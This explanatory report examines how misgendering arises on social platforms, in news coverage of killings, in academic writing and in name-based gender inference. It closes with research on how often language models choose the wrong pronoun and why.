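GLAAD criticised the Board for describing the posts as public debate while acknowledging that they misgendered identifiable people. The group added that a prominent anti-LGBTQ account had reshared both posts, which shows how a private person can suddenly get as much attention as a celebrity. The coach Linda Blade argued in a submission on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* that Meta shouldn't police sex-based language. Blade called it a normal way of speaking and suggested that anyone it insults can unfollow or block the speaker. For people who use "he" and "she" to refer to sex, a ban would mean avoiding words they believe to be accurate. But blocking protects only the person who blocks, so it would not have prevented the bathroom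 video from getting 43,000 views.

The Board also asked Meta to let users nominate trusted accounts that could report bullying for them. Meta replied in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, updated June 2025) that it was "assessing feasibility". Meta defends self-reporting on the grounds that it helps moderators tell bullying from banter among friends, and that people could abuse a system of reporting for others. Nominated accounts would largely address the first concern, because the target would have chosen who reports for them.

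The Board also recommended removing the word "transgenderism" from the Hateful Conduct policy because it thought rules should use neutral language. Meta was still assessing this in March 2026, according to The Advocate's *Meta continues using transphobic company language despite its Oversight Board’s warning*, and the word was still in the policy in late October.

### The rules in late 2026

Suppose Councillor Webb posts "Marsh is a man" under a photograph of her. The platform's response depends on where he posts it and how well known she is. The table combines X's rule with Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy, as they stood in mid-2026.

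| Person misgendered | Facebook, Instagram and Threads | X |
|---|---|---|
| Private adult | Prohibited, but the person must report it | Reduced visibility where local law requires it, if the person reports it |
| Private minor, or a minor who became a public figure involuntarily | Prohibited, with no need for a report from the person | Same as above |
| Adult public figure, or a minor classed as a voluntary public figure | No protection from misgendering alone | Same as above |

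If Marsh is a private individual, she can get the post removed from Facebook by reporting it herself. Meta counts people who receive "substantial news coverage" as public figures, so she could lose that protection if enough articles covered her peat surveys. The studies that count misgendering cover only public figures, who would mostly have no protection on either company's platforms.

TikTok and Pinterest had policies explicitly prohibiting targeted misgendering and deadnaming in April 2023, when GLAAD compared them with Twitter. That comparison is too old to establish TikTok's policy in late 2026, and it doesn't show what YouTube allows now.

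### When the platform guesses

X, formerly Twitter, assigns a gender to users who have never stated one, although it won't decide whether a post misgenders someone until it hears from that person. It infers gender mainly for advertisers. When Twitter introduced gender targeting, Underwood (2012) explained on the company's blog that a beauty brand could now advertise to women without also paying to reach uninterested men. In a privacy notice quoted by Inverse, Twitter later added that inferring gender helped people find content and helped keep the platform safe. The practice is common, and BuzzFeed News' *Twitter Has Been Guessing Your Gender And People Are Pissed* noted that Google does it too.

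Software of this kind starts with accounts already labelled with their owners' gender. It learns which features are more common among the men and which among the women, then checks new accounts for them. Useful features include first names, profile pictures, word choice, the gender of the person's connections, and the posts they like. If Marsh calls herself "H. Marsh", writes about drainage and mostly follows male engineers, each of those clues could push the guess towards "male". X doesn't publish its code, so nobody outside the company knows which clues it uses or how much weight each gets.

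*A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) describes research on Facebook in which software guessed gender correctly about 60% of the time from a single "like", 70% from five and 93% from around 250. The remaining errors fall on people whose habits are unusual for their gender, and on every nonbinary user if the only possible answers are "male" and "female".

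Underwood claimed that Twitter's system was more than 90% accurate, based on a panel of human testers, and said the company made no guess when it couldn't predict reliably. If the testers judged from users' profiles, they relied on much the same clues as the software, so their agreement with its guesses is weak evidence that the users would agree too.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues surveyed 109 people through Twitter over four days in May 2020, asking them to look up the gender in their Twitter settings and report whether it was right. It was wrong for 19% of respondents overall, 8% of straight men, 16% of straight women and 25% of gay men. The researchers had predicted that Twitter would misclassify gay men more often than straight men, and considered this confirmed. But only six gay men and two straight men were misclassified, so the difference could be due to chance.

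The 19% could be too high, because people whom Twitter had misgendered may have been more willing to answer. It could also be too low, because 16 respondents had given Twitter their gender themselves, and all but one of them found it correct. Leaving them out raises the error rate to about 22%. Another 61% of respondents couldn't remember whether they had told Twitter their gender.

*User perceptions of misgendering algorithms* (Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey, avoided some of these problems. It recruited 1,523 X users in November 2023 through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. It measured errors only among the roughly 720 who said they hadn't given a gender when they signed up. X had the wrong gender for 13% of women and 7% of men. X was wrong for 40% of respondents the study classes as non-cisgender and 6% of cisgender respondents.

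The gap between women and men is less certain, because it is not statistically significant under the stricter of two corrections for running several tests at once. The gap for non-cisgender people remains significant under both. Straight respondents also had fewer errors than others (5% against 18%), but that difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for sex and for how people present their gender. This fits the idea that the software relies on signs of masculinity and femininity and has no direct access to anyone's identity. Most respondents lived in Europe or Africa and all answered in English, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

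Many respondents hadn't known that X assumed their gender. About three-quarters of those who took a side disagreed that it should, and those it had misgendered objected more strongly to being unable to remove the label. One person X had labelled male, who mostly posted about research and politics, asked, "is twitter implying that these are male activities and not female?"

Unlike Webb's post, a wrong label in X's settings isn't visible to other users, and Marsh might never see it either. On a computer, finding it took several menus and a password, and the researchers found no way to reach it in the mobile app. It affects her mostly indirectly, through the advertisements and posts X chooses for her. European data protection law may give her a right to have it corrected, but lawyers disagree about whether the law covers inferred data. To use that right, she would have to tell X her gender,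 which she may have left blank on purpose.

Researchers often guess users' gender with similar methods, for instance to find out who gets harassed online. *Categorizing the non-categorical* compared the common approaches and found that they consistently misgender nonbinary users or leave them out of the analysis. These methods therefore can't be used to count misgendering of private users. Software that guessed each target's gender from a profile would make most of its mistakes about gender-diverse people, so it would mark some correct pronouns as wrong and some wrong ones as correct.

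## How does misgendering enter news reports and academic writing?

Reporters and academics often misgender people by copying an older text, as both did with Helen Marsh. Newspapers and journals have procedures for correcting mistakes, but someone has to notice them and an editor has to agree that they are mistakes. Most of the evidence about misgendering in news comes from coverage of killings. In academic writing, researchers have mainly studied how papers label their participants and how software guesses authors' gender.

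### From the police to the archive

A reporter covering a killing can't ask the victim which name and pronouns to use, so the first report usually relies on the police. On 5 July 2026, someone shot and killed Jayla McGee, a Black transgender 19-year-old, in Belle Glade, Florida. According to The Advocate's *A Black trans teen was shot and killed in Florida* (2026), the sheriff's office described her as "an adult male" and deadnamed her. Posts advertising her vigil called her Jayla, while others used a different name. More than three weeks later, no news outlet in the area had covered the killing, so none had repeated the error. A local reporter who took up the story would have found that the official statement contradicted the vigil posts.

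Police usually take a victim's name and gender from identity documents, which are often out of date because changing them can be difficult. In a 2015 survey of transgender Americans, only 11% had the right name and gender on all their documents (Paterson, 2020, *News outlets misidentified nearly two out of three victims of anti-trans violence*). Metro Weekly's *ProPublica*, which summarizes an investigation by the non-profit newsroom of that name, blames rigid identification rules and outdated ideas about gender. Police need a victim's legal name for their files and to find relatives, but that doesn't explain why they should give reporters only the legal name when the victim's friends know another.

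Local outlets then repeat the police statement, and other outlets copy them. Paterson, who works for the progressive watchdog Media Matters, found at least 139 articles from 109 outlets, including CNN and the Associated Press, that misgendered or deadnamed transgender people killed in the United States in 2020. Police had already misgendered or deadnamed at least 18 of the 23 victims in these articles.

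Outlets had corrected only 18 of the 139 articles by the time Paterson published the count in November 2020, and only one, The Dallas Morning News, added a note about the change. The Augusta Chronicle corrected the name of the park where a victim's body was found in its report on her killing, but left her name and gender wrong. Its staff were willing to fix factual errors, so either nobody had told them about her name and gender or they didn't regard these as errors.

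Reporters can also use the wrong name for a victim they know is transgender. Columbia Journalism Review described the killings of two trans women in New Orleans within days of each other. Early reports identified one of them as a trans woman but still used her legal name.

### How often reports misgender victims

Three organisations have published counts for the United States. ProPublica looked at how police identified victims in killings since the start of 2015. In *Under Attack*, the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, counted cases in which a deadname was released. Paterson counted victims misidentified in at least one news article.

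| Count | Killings | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | 85, from January 2015 | Victim identified by an abandoned name or gender | 74 (87%) |
| SPLC | 23, January to October 2018 | Deadname released | 11 (48%) |
| Paterson | 37, January to November 2020 | Wrong name or gender in at least one article | 23 (62%) |

The differences between the rows don't show a trend, because each organisation counted something different. A victim whom the police called "a man" without giving any name would count for ProPublica but not for the SPLC. None of the three figures is a share of articles, so in Paterson's count, one bad report among fifty good ones has the same effect as fifty bad ones. Paterson also acknowledges that the count misses articles that outlets corrected before anyone saved a copy.

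The true rates are probably higher, because misgendering can keep a killing from being counted. Human Rights Campaign's *Fatal Violence Against Transgender and Gender Non-Conforming People in the United States* (2025) lists 399 killings since 2013. The group, which campaigns for LGBTQ rights, says "at least" because many cases go unreported or misreported. If police and reporters all call a trans woman by her deadname and nobody who knew her objects, the people compiling such a list may never learn that she was transgender. *Visibly Unknown* (Wood, Carrillo and Monk-Turner, 2022) describes how the blogger Monica Roberts identified misreported victims. When she heard that a trans person had been killed, she searched local news for a victim reported under a legal name and published the match.

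Wood and colleagues studied reports on 23 transgender women of colour killed in 2016 and identified misgendering as one of five recurring themes, along with the trivialisation of the murders and the grief of relatives. Identifying misgendering as a theme does not establish how often it occurred. They also describe a 2013 article in Cleveland's Plain Dealer that used "he" throughout for a trans woman and called her an "oddly dressed body" in its headline. Osborn (2022), in *U.S. News Coverage of Transgender Victims of Fatal Violence*, analysed 316 articles about all 27 transgender people known to have been killed in 2016 and compared language that affirmed their genders with language that undermined them.

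*A Comparative Content Analysis of the News Media Framing of Trans Homicide* (Avalos) compared 124 articles about 15 trans men and 15 trans women killed between 2016 and 2022. Positive and neutral portrayals outnumbered negative ones for both groups, but the articles used language that undermined the trans men's identities more often than the trans women's. Sevilla Requena's sample of X posts showed the opposite pattern, but both comparisons involve too few people to show which group fares worse in general.

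The tone of an article is a poor guide to whether it misgenders its subject. A sympathetic report can still do so, for example by quoting a grieving mother who uses her daughter's old name. Avalos found that relatives, friends, police and journalists all contributed both to humanising victims and to undermining their identities.

These studies all concern people who were killed, so they don't measure how often newspapers make mistakes like "Mr Marsh" in a story about peat, where the subject is alive and can ask for a correction.

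### What style guides require

The Trans Journalists Association's *Resources for covering violence against trans and nonbinary people* tells reporters to address people as they wish. It says that if a dead person's identity is clear, reporters should not print the deadname "for any reason", even in a direct quotation. This rules out the old obituary formula "Jane Doe, born John Doe".

When a person's gender identity isn't clear, the association advises reporters to treat it like any other unconfirmed fact and explain the uncertainty. Reporters can't confirm it from a name, a photograph or a police report. Friends and local LGBTQ groups may know more than relatives do, but reporters should be aware of every source's limits. Fake social media profiles sometimes appear after a death. GLAAD's *Doubly Victimized* likewise warns that police, witnesses and even family may give reporters wrong details.

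The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, has a slightly looser rule. It allows a previous name if readers need it to understand the news or if the person asks for it. A story about an athlete who won medals under an earlier name, for example, might include that name. AP also accepts "they" for a person who uses it, but has advised against neopronouns, saying most readers don't recognise them. A reporter following that advice could refer to Noor Vance, who uses "xe", only by name, even while using pronouns for everyone else in the article.

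Quotations that misgender someone are harder to handle. The Trans Journalists Association would have the reporter change Councillor Webb's remark to "[She] has no business surveying our bog". This spares Marsh the wrong pronoun, but it hides that Webb misgendered her, which voters might want to know. The reporter could instead paraphrase the remark and add that Webb referred to Marsh as a man.

Some publications reject these rules and choose pronouns by sex. Their editors think "she" would mislead readers about Marsh, particularly in stories about crime or sport, where they consider a person's sex relevant. A reporter can give readers that information by stating that someone is transgender when it matters to the story, and still write "she". This won't satisfy an editor who believes the pronoun itself is false.

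The association advises correcting an error in an old article "like any other", without repeating it. Paterson recommends an editor's note explaining the change. The newspaper could write "An earlier version of this article gave Dr Marsh the wrong title", which acknowledges the edit without printing "Mr". Correcting the text may not be enough, since a name can also remain in a web address or photo caption. The Trans Journalists Association's *Stylebook and Coverage Guide* (2023) has a separate entry on "web assets" that deadname or misgender someone.

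### Wikipedia and Wikidata

The English Wikipedia's style manual tells editors to use gendered words that fit a person's latest stated identity, and to do so for every period of that person's life unless the person prefers otherwise.

Under Wikipedia's rules, if a living transgender person wasn't notable under a former name, that name should not appear anywhere on the site, even if reliable newspapers have printed it. If the person was notable under that name, the article gives it near the beginning, because readers may search for it. The rule is less strict for people who have died. Marsh published under her old name until she was 34, so editors might argue over whether those papers made her notable.

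Wikidata, a related database, stores facts as short entries that programs can read. It has one field for "sex or gender", although the two can differ, and someone who fills it in for Marsh may mean either. Editors can keep several values with dates, which works well for someone whose gender has changed, but a program that reads only the first value or ignores the dates could pick the wrong one. Wikidata also has a field for a birth name, so a deadname that editors have kept out of Marsh's Wikipedia article could appear in her Wikidata entry, and other software can copy it from there.

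### How researchers describe participants

Suppose a trans man joins a study of sleep. The form asks for his "sex", male or female, and he ticks "female" because he assumes the researchers want to know about his body. If the paper then reports results for "the 40 women", it misgenders him. Researchers sometimes need to know participants' sex, but they can report it without misgendering him by writing "the 40 participants recorded as female at birth".

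The psychologists Gávi Ansara and Peter Hegarty examined 94 articles on children's gender identity and expression, published between 1999 and 2008. They looked for wording that contradicted a child's own account of their gender, which they called misgendering, and for wording that treated the child's account as a disorder. Misgendering was less common. They found no overall change in this language over the decade, although the American Psychological Association adopted a policy against discrimination in 2008. Mental health professionals used more of it than other authors. So did a group of researchers connected with the field's most prolific author, and their articles were also more influential.

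Ansara and Hegarty's *Methodologies of misgendering* (2014) recommends changes to psychological research methods. Schoenike's *A Wolf in Wolf's Clothing*, a review openly hostile to one prominent psychologist's work, applies their framework to his articles from 2010 to 2022.

Calling an eight-year-old patient "the child" would be more cautious than using "he" because of the sex on the record, at least until the patient is old enough for the question of identity to be settled. A clinician could argue that "he" avoids assuming that the child's present identity will last, but "he" also makes an assumption about that identity.

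Reviews of other fields suggest that researchers rarely record gender carefully. *The gender and geography of publishing* reviewed 280 research articles in medical and global health journals and found that 72% reported participants' sex or gender, but only 6% stated how the researchers had determined it. Only two articles reported any transgender or nonbinary participants. In most of the others, readers can't tell whether "women" means people who said they were women or people with an F in their medical records.

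*A sex- and gender-based analysis of alcohol treatment intervention research involving youth* counted 54 of 86 studies as inaccurate because they described participants' genders as "male" and "female" rather than as men and women. This figure measures loose terminology rather than the rate of misgendering, because listing a man's gender as "male" in a table doesn't misgender him.

*Implications for cisgender female underrepresentation, small sample sizes, and misgendering* offers a more direct estimate for sport science. Among 151,043 participants in one journal's studies, researchers recorded one as transgender and three as "other". If between 2% and 5% were transgender or nonbinary, as surveys of Americans suggest, the researchers could have recorded the wrong gender for roughly 3,000 to 7,600 people. The estimate assumes that volunteers for sport studies resemble the general population.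 It also counts every unrecorded transgender person as an error, although a trans man listed as "male" has the right label. The true number of errors is probably lower, but it is not believable that only one of the 151,043 participants was transgender.

Research about gender-diverse people can also misgender them. Baleige and Denis (2025), in *A Trans and Queer Discursive Approach to Gender Diversity and Misgendering*, re-examined what participants had reported in a study for the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They argue that biomedical research makes participants' genders invisible when it treats social norms as facts of nature.

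### Guessing authors' gender from their names

Researchers who want to know whether women publish less than men, or wait longer for a decision on their papers, need the gender of thousands of authors, which journals rarely record. Most use name-based gender inference. The software uses a list of people whose gender is on record, such as a register of births, to calculate the share of people with each name who are women. If 77% of the Leslies on the list are women, it labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23% wrong.

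Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, tested four such tools on 19,924 people who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication journals between 2015 and 2020. They compared these people's survey answers with what the tools inferred from the names on their articles. The most popular tool, genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people overall, but the errors were very uneven.

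| Group | Given the wrong gender |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Nonbinary people | 100% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Transgender men | 8% |
| Transgender people who had changed their first name | 69% |
| Women who had changed their first name | 9% |
| Men who had changed their first name | 1% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Chinese men | 13% |

The tool was wrong about women 3.5 times as often as about men, roughly 7% against 2%. It has no nonbinary category, which explains most of its errors about transgender people, since 92% of the transgender people it misgendered were nonbinary. The tool will usually give a trans woman the right label on papers she publishes as Helen, but not on those under her old name. A study that includes both sets may count her as two people, one of each gender.

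The errors for Chinese authors have a different cause. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, that are written with different characters but both become "Wei" in Latin letters. English-language databases keep only the Latin spelling, so more data cannot recover the difference. These errors can ruin a study as well as offend the people in it. If the software labels nearly half of Chinese women as men, a comparison of how journals treat Chinese women and men will mix up the two groups.

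Some researchers who used these methods have since turned against them. *Reflections on Gender Analyses of Bibliographic Corpora* criticises an approach its authors used in an earlier study, because the results are hard to check and the method excludes anyone who isn't a man or a woman. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) sets out the objections to inferring any personal characteristic from a name. Three of its authors are trans and have names that inference software would probably fail to interpret.

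Researchers still infer authors' gender from their names, though with more caveats. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review*, published in January 2026, labelled an author only if at least 90% of people with that name had the same recorded gender. Leslie counts as unisex, so authors with that name get no label. This rule avoids many wrong guesses, but it drops a lot of people from the analysis and still counts a nonbinary author called Helen as "probably female".

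*Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities*, from July 2026, acknowledges that asking people is the most valid method but says this was not possible on that scale. It gives figures for whole research communities, one of the uses that Lockhart and colleagues consider more defensible than labelling individuals.

Lockhart and colleagues advise against inferring gender from names when the research question doesn't justify it, and recommend the method mainly for studying how other people perceive a name. That distinction is useful for judging the study of review times. If editors take longer over papers because the author's name looks female, the software measures the right thing, even for a nonbinary Helen. If women's papers take longer for some other reason, such as women having less time to make revisions, the researchers need to know which authors are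 women, and a name is only a rough guide to that.

### Old names in the scholarly record

When Marsh changed her name, her 2016 paper was already on the journal's website as a web page and a PDF. Indexes such as Web of Science and Google Scholar had their own records of it, and colleagues had saved the reference in their bibliography software. Dozens of later papers had cited it under "Marsh, P."

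Until a few years ago, an author in her position could usually get only a published correction, which announced the change to everyone. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research, adopted a policy on name changes in 2019, and Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley had followed by the end of 2021. Under a typical policy, the author asks the publisher privately and needs no legal documents. The publisher replaces the name on the web page and in the PDF, then sends the new details to indexes. It doesn't publish a notice or tell the co-authors unless the author agrees.

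Other people can keep citing the corrected paper under the old name for years. A colleague who saved the reference in 2017 will insert "Marsh, P." into a new paper without looking at the journal's page, and others will copy it from there. An index may take a long time to update its record, or may create a second one and split her citations as if she were two people. Marsh's publisher has no control over reference lists in other companies' journals, and publishers usually don't change the references in old papers. Wikipedia's style guidance is also to keep authors' names in citations as published, so her old name could remain in a footnote there.

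Some editors and archivists object to changing papers without a notice. Journals are supposed to preserve what they published, and readers trust them partly because corrections are public. If a publisher can change a name without notice, readers can't be sure that it hasn't changed a result. A person following an old citation to "Peter Marsh" may think they have found the wrong paper. A historian studying whether readers cited women less in 2016 would see "Helen" on an article that those readers knew as Peter's.

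Supporters of silent changes reply that an author's name isn't a finding, so replacing it affects none of the evidence in the paper. Most articles have a permanent identifier that still leads readers to the right page after the name changes. A public notice would defeat the purpose by linking the old name to the new one and revealing to readers that the author is transgender. The publisher can keep the original version privately and state in its general policy that it sometimes updates names without a notice.

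The reply is convincing for an author's own name, because Marsh could lose control over who knows that she is transgender, and readers lose very little. The historian's problem is real but rare, and access to the private record on request would solve most of it. News editors can follow a different rule for reports of killings, because if a report already describes the victim as transgender, a note that her name has been corrected reveals nothing more.

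The argument applies less easily to what other people wrote about her. The article that praises "his method" belongs to its authors, and changing "his" to "her" would alter their text, if only by one word. The publisher could ask them to approve the change, but it would then be contacting people who may not know that Peter Marsh is now Helen.

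## How often do language models misgender people, and why?

The rate depends on the pronoun, the model and the test. In a 2023 study, models given texts that stated a person's pronouns chose the wrong one about a quarter of the time for "he" and "she", and more than nine times in ten for neopronouns. Two years later, the best chatbots chose the right pronoun almost every time on this kind of test. But one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o, still often changed "they" to "he" or "she" when it rewrote a short message.

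### One test item, step by step

Hossain and colleagues built their 2023 test, MISGENDERED, from short items. In one item, the first sentence gives Aamari's pronouns as "xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself". The second is "Aamari was very stoic", and the third is "___ rarely showed any emotion", where the correct answer is "Xe".

A program fills the gap with each of 11 pronouns in turn, so one version begins "He rarely", another "They rarely" and another "Xe rarely". It then calculates the probability the model assigns to each version, and the most probable one counts as the model's answer. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, that was "He". In four similar items about Aamari, GPT-J's answers were "her" instead of "xem", "their" instead of "xyr", "his" instead of "xyrs" and, correctly, "xemself", so it used four different sets of pronouns for one person across the five items.

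This probability-based test checks which pronoun a model gives the highest probability in a fixed sentence. Random guessing would be right one time in 11, or 9%. Across 19 models, average accuracy was 76% for "he" and "she", 34% for "they" and 8% for neopronouns, which is slightly worse than guessing. *Do They Understand Them?* quotes the same study's figure for "they" as 31%.

Accuracy varied widely between models. In the OPT family, the smallest model got "they" right 21% of the time and the largest 94%. Accuracy also depended on how many forms of a pronoun the item gave. For neopronouns, it was 4.8% when the item gave only two forms, as in "xe/xem", and 9.4% when it gave all five. People often give just two, so a model needs to have learned the other three from its training text.

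### Rare words and broken words

Training text contains very few neopronouns. Hossain and colleagues counted the documents containing each pronoun in three large collections of text that developers use to train models.

| Pronoun | C4 | OpenWebText | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 552.7 million | 15.8 million | 161.9 million |
| she | 348.0 million | 5.5 million | 68.0 million |
| they | 769.3 million | 13.5 million | 180.4 million |
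| xe | 2.5 million | 2,300 | 133,400 |
| co | 172.0 million | 1.3 million | 27.7 million |

In OpenWebText, "he" appears in nearly 7,000 times as many documents as the neopronoun "xe". Even these counts overstate how often neopronouns are used, because they include other uses of the same letters. One of the top documents for "co", for example, was a sign company's list of towns in Colorado, with the state abbreviated to "CO". "They" is as common as "he", but mostly as a plural, so a model trains on far fewer examples of "they" referring to one named person.

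Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the words that came next in its training texts. In millions of those texts, the next pronoun after a sentence about a named person was "he" or "she". A statement that Aamari uses "xe" should outweigh that pattern, but few training texts state someone's pronouns and then use them.

Rarity also causes problems before training starts. A model processes text as words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build with byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words such as "her" end up as one piece, but "xem" is too rare, so the model receives it as "x" and "em".

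In *Tokenization Matters*, Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) found that neopronoun forms break into 1.87 pieces on average, compared with 1.20 for the forms of "he" and "she", of which only "himself" and "herself" split. "Thon" becomes "th" and "on", and "faer" becomes "fa" and "er". These pieces also occur in many unrelated words, so what the model learns about them has little to do with pronouns.

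They then tested four small open models from the Pythia family. When an item stated that someone used "xe", the models chose it less than 1% of the time. When the models had to choose among the five forms of "xe", they picked the wrong one in 76% to 80% of items, about as often as a random choice would. When some versions of a sentence had an extra word before the pronoun, as in "those xe", the models preferred one of these ungrammatical versions at least 85% of the time. They hardly treated "xe" as a pronoun. But "xe" itself isn't split, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

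The best evidence that splitting matters comes from Ovalle and colleagues, who tried to fix it by giving each neopronoun form its own vocabulary entry and training the models further on text containing neopronouns. Accuracy reached 58.4% at best, compared with 14.1% after further training with the words still split. In most of the models, adjusting only the vocabulary entries worked better than adjusting the whole model, probably because it let the new words benefit from what the model had already learned about "he" and "she".

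A model can also learn to use a rare pronoun from examples in its prompt. When Hossain and colleagues put worked examples before each item, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16.5% to 51.6% with two examples and 64.7% with twenty. But its accuracy on "they" fell from 92.5% to 80.7%, and GPT-J did worse on neopronouns with twenty examples than with six.

### Names and other people

First names affect which pronouns a model chooses, even when the text states the person's pronouns. The table gives the models' average accuracy in the 2023 test.

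| First name | Text states "she" | Text states "he" | Text states "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 91.4% | 34.7% | 27.3% |
| Masculine | 44.2% | 92.1% | 28.3% |
| Unisex | 81.9% | 83.3% | 38.3% |

A trans woman who kept the name Peter would therefore have got the right pronoun less than half the time, even straight after a sentence saying she uses "she". For neopronouns, the names with the highest accuracy were all unisex, such as "True" and "Harvest", while "Helen" was among the ten with the lowest. The names came from American birth records, so the pattern may differ for names from elsewhere.

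Models make a different kind of error when the text mentions a second person. RUFF, a test that Vagrant Gautam and colleagues published in 2024, introduces someone by occupation and pronoun, sometimes adds sentences about another person, and then leaves a gap for the pronoun of the person introduced first. In one item, a technician uses "they" and a customer uses "she". A model that fills the technician's gap with "she" repeats the most recent pronoun, while the answer "he" matches the stereotype about technicians. Adding one sentence about a second person cut accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no mistakes on these items.

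In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes inside open models. They ran a model on two texts, copied part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and checked whether its choice of pronoun changed as expected. They found signals for all three habits: linking the technician to "they", repeating the latest pronoun and following the stereotype. A combination of the three accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' predictions.

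That fit is a little less impressive because the models could choose only among "he", "she" and "they". The signals for the correct link and for the stereotype also overlapped and were hard to tell apart. Still, the experiment changed the models' answers by changing their internal activity, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a pattern in their errors. The result suggests that a model can represent the right pronoun internally and still produce the wrong one because another tendency is stronger.

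*GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on German items and found that mentioning a second person still caused many errors, even though German articles and nouns also indicate gender, which should make the task easier. In one model, 86% of the errors with one added sentence came from repeating the other person's pronoun. Without an earlier example of the pronoun, the models almost never chose the neopronouns *xier* and *en*, even after a noun in a gender-neutral form. According to *GRUFF*, a separate 2026 paper by Gautam found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, barely beat chance on English items with more than one person.

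### The results from mid-2025

MISGENDERED items mention only one person, and newer chatbots do much better on them. *Do They Understand Them?* tested five models in July 2025 on MISGENDERED+, an extended version. The table shows the models' accuracy when given no worked examples.

| Model | he | she | they | Eight neopronouns, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 95.3% to 98.9% |
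| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 64.9% to 85.4% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 49.1% to 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 1.2% to 70.0% |

GPT-4o scored above 95% on all 11 sets of pronouns. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet got every "xe" item right and did worst on "he". Ovalle and colleagues list GPT-4 and Claude among the models that use byte-pair encoding, which can split a pronoun into pieces, so splitting apparently makes a pronoun harder to learn but not impossible.

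DeepSeek-V3's 21% on "he" more likely reflects trouble with the task, for instance with the kind of answer expected, than poor English. A few worked examples raised the score to 78%, and raised "they" from 24% to 99.7%. *Do They Understand Them?* suggests that DeepSeek's training text may have contained less English, but a few examples could hardly make up for that. The 2023 method of comparing complete sentences avoided trouble with instructions because the model didn't have to follow any.

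The high scores may also overstate how well models do, because Hossain and colleagues published their items in 2023 and later models may have trained on them. MISGENDERED+ adds new sentences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In a separate multiple-choice task, models read a sentence such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and chose whether the person was male, female or non-binary. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 95%, which also suggests that its trouble filling the gaps had little to do with understanding pronouns. Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer for only 41.7% of sentences that combined a feminine name with "he", compared with 98.5% when the name was masculine. For feminine names with "he", Qwen2.5-72B scored 52.8% and GPT-4o scored 98.2%.

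Names clearly still influenced some of these models. But the task accepts only "male" as the right answer for anyone who uses "he", even though "non-binary" is a reasonable guess when a woman's name comes with "he". Claude also filled about 90% of the "he" gaps correctly, so the 41.7% doesn't mean that it would call such a person "she".

### What models associate with being a man or a woman

When a text doesn't state someone's pronouns, a model has to rely on associations from its training. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) examined these associations in 16 open models in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*. They gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of seven endings, including "a man", "a woman", "transgender" and "nonbinary". The most likely of the seven was always "a man" or "a woman".

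For comparison, they calculated the probability of 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". One model, T5-3B, gave "transgender", "nonbinary" and the three other gender-diverse terms a lower probability than the typical random noun. Mixtral, a much larger model, did the same with "genderqueer" and "genderfluid". The models also associated gender-diverse terms more strongly with mental illness than with physical illness.

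The link between sex characteristics and gender was stronger in larger models (a rank correlation of 0.89 with model size). Hafner and colleagues consider this harmful because it ties gender to the body. But most people with a prostate are men, and a program that gets better at predicting text will learn that. The association becomes an error when a model applies it to someone despite information to the contrary. For example, a model summarising a clinic's letter about a trans man's cervical screening might change "he" to "she". Their study measured associations between words and didn't test pronouns, so how often this happens is unknown.

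### Rewriting a text and describing a voice

People often ask chatbots to rewrite or summarise text. In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether models misgender people when rewriting, using 640 short texts by 100 writers. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to turn each text into journalism or make it funnier. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person less than 5% of the time. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often introduced "he" or "she", usually following stereotypes.

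One message referred to Mrs Thompson as "they" throughout. GPT-4o changed this to "she" in its own sentences but kept "they" inside a quotation. In another text, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband", and GPT-4o wrote "her husband", apparently because it treated anyone with a husband as a woman. Gemini sometimes read singular "they" as plural, and referred to one roofer as "these guys".

Most of these changes are guesses rather than clear cases of misgendering. None of the texts states anyone's pronouns, and a writer may use "they" for a roofer because the roofer's gender doesn't matter. "She" is a fair guess for someone called "Mrs". But if Noor Vance's colleague writes "they" in a message because Vance uses "they" at work, the model has no way to distinguish that "they" from the roofer's, even though Vance's matters more.

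Models that process speech can also guess a speaker's gender from their voice. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) describes a test in which a model is given a recording with no gendered pronouns and asked to describe the speaker's voice, including age. Models often reply with a phrase like "in her twenties", and software records the pronoun. The paper warns that a model that can no longer detect gender in a voice may choose pronouns arbitrarily. Reducing one kind of gender bias could therefore increase misgendering, though voice is an unreliable guide to gender in any case, particularly for trans people.

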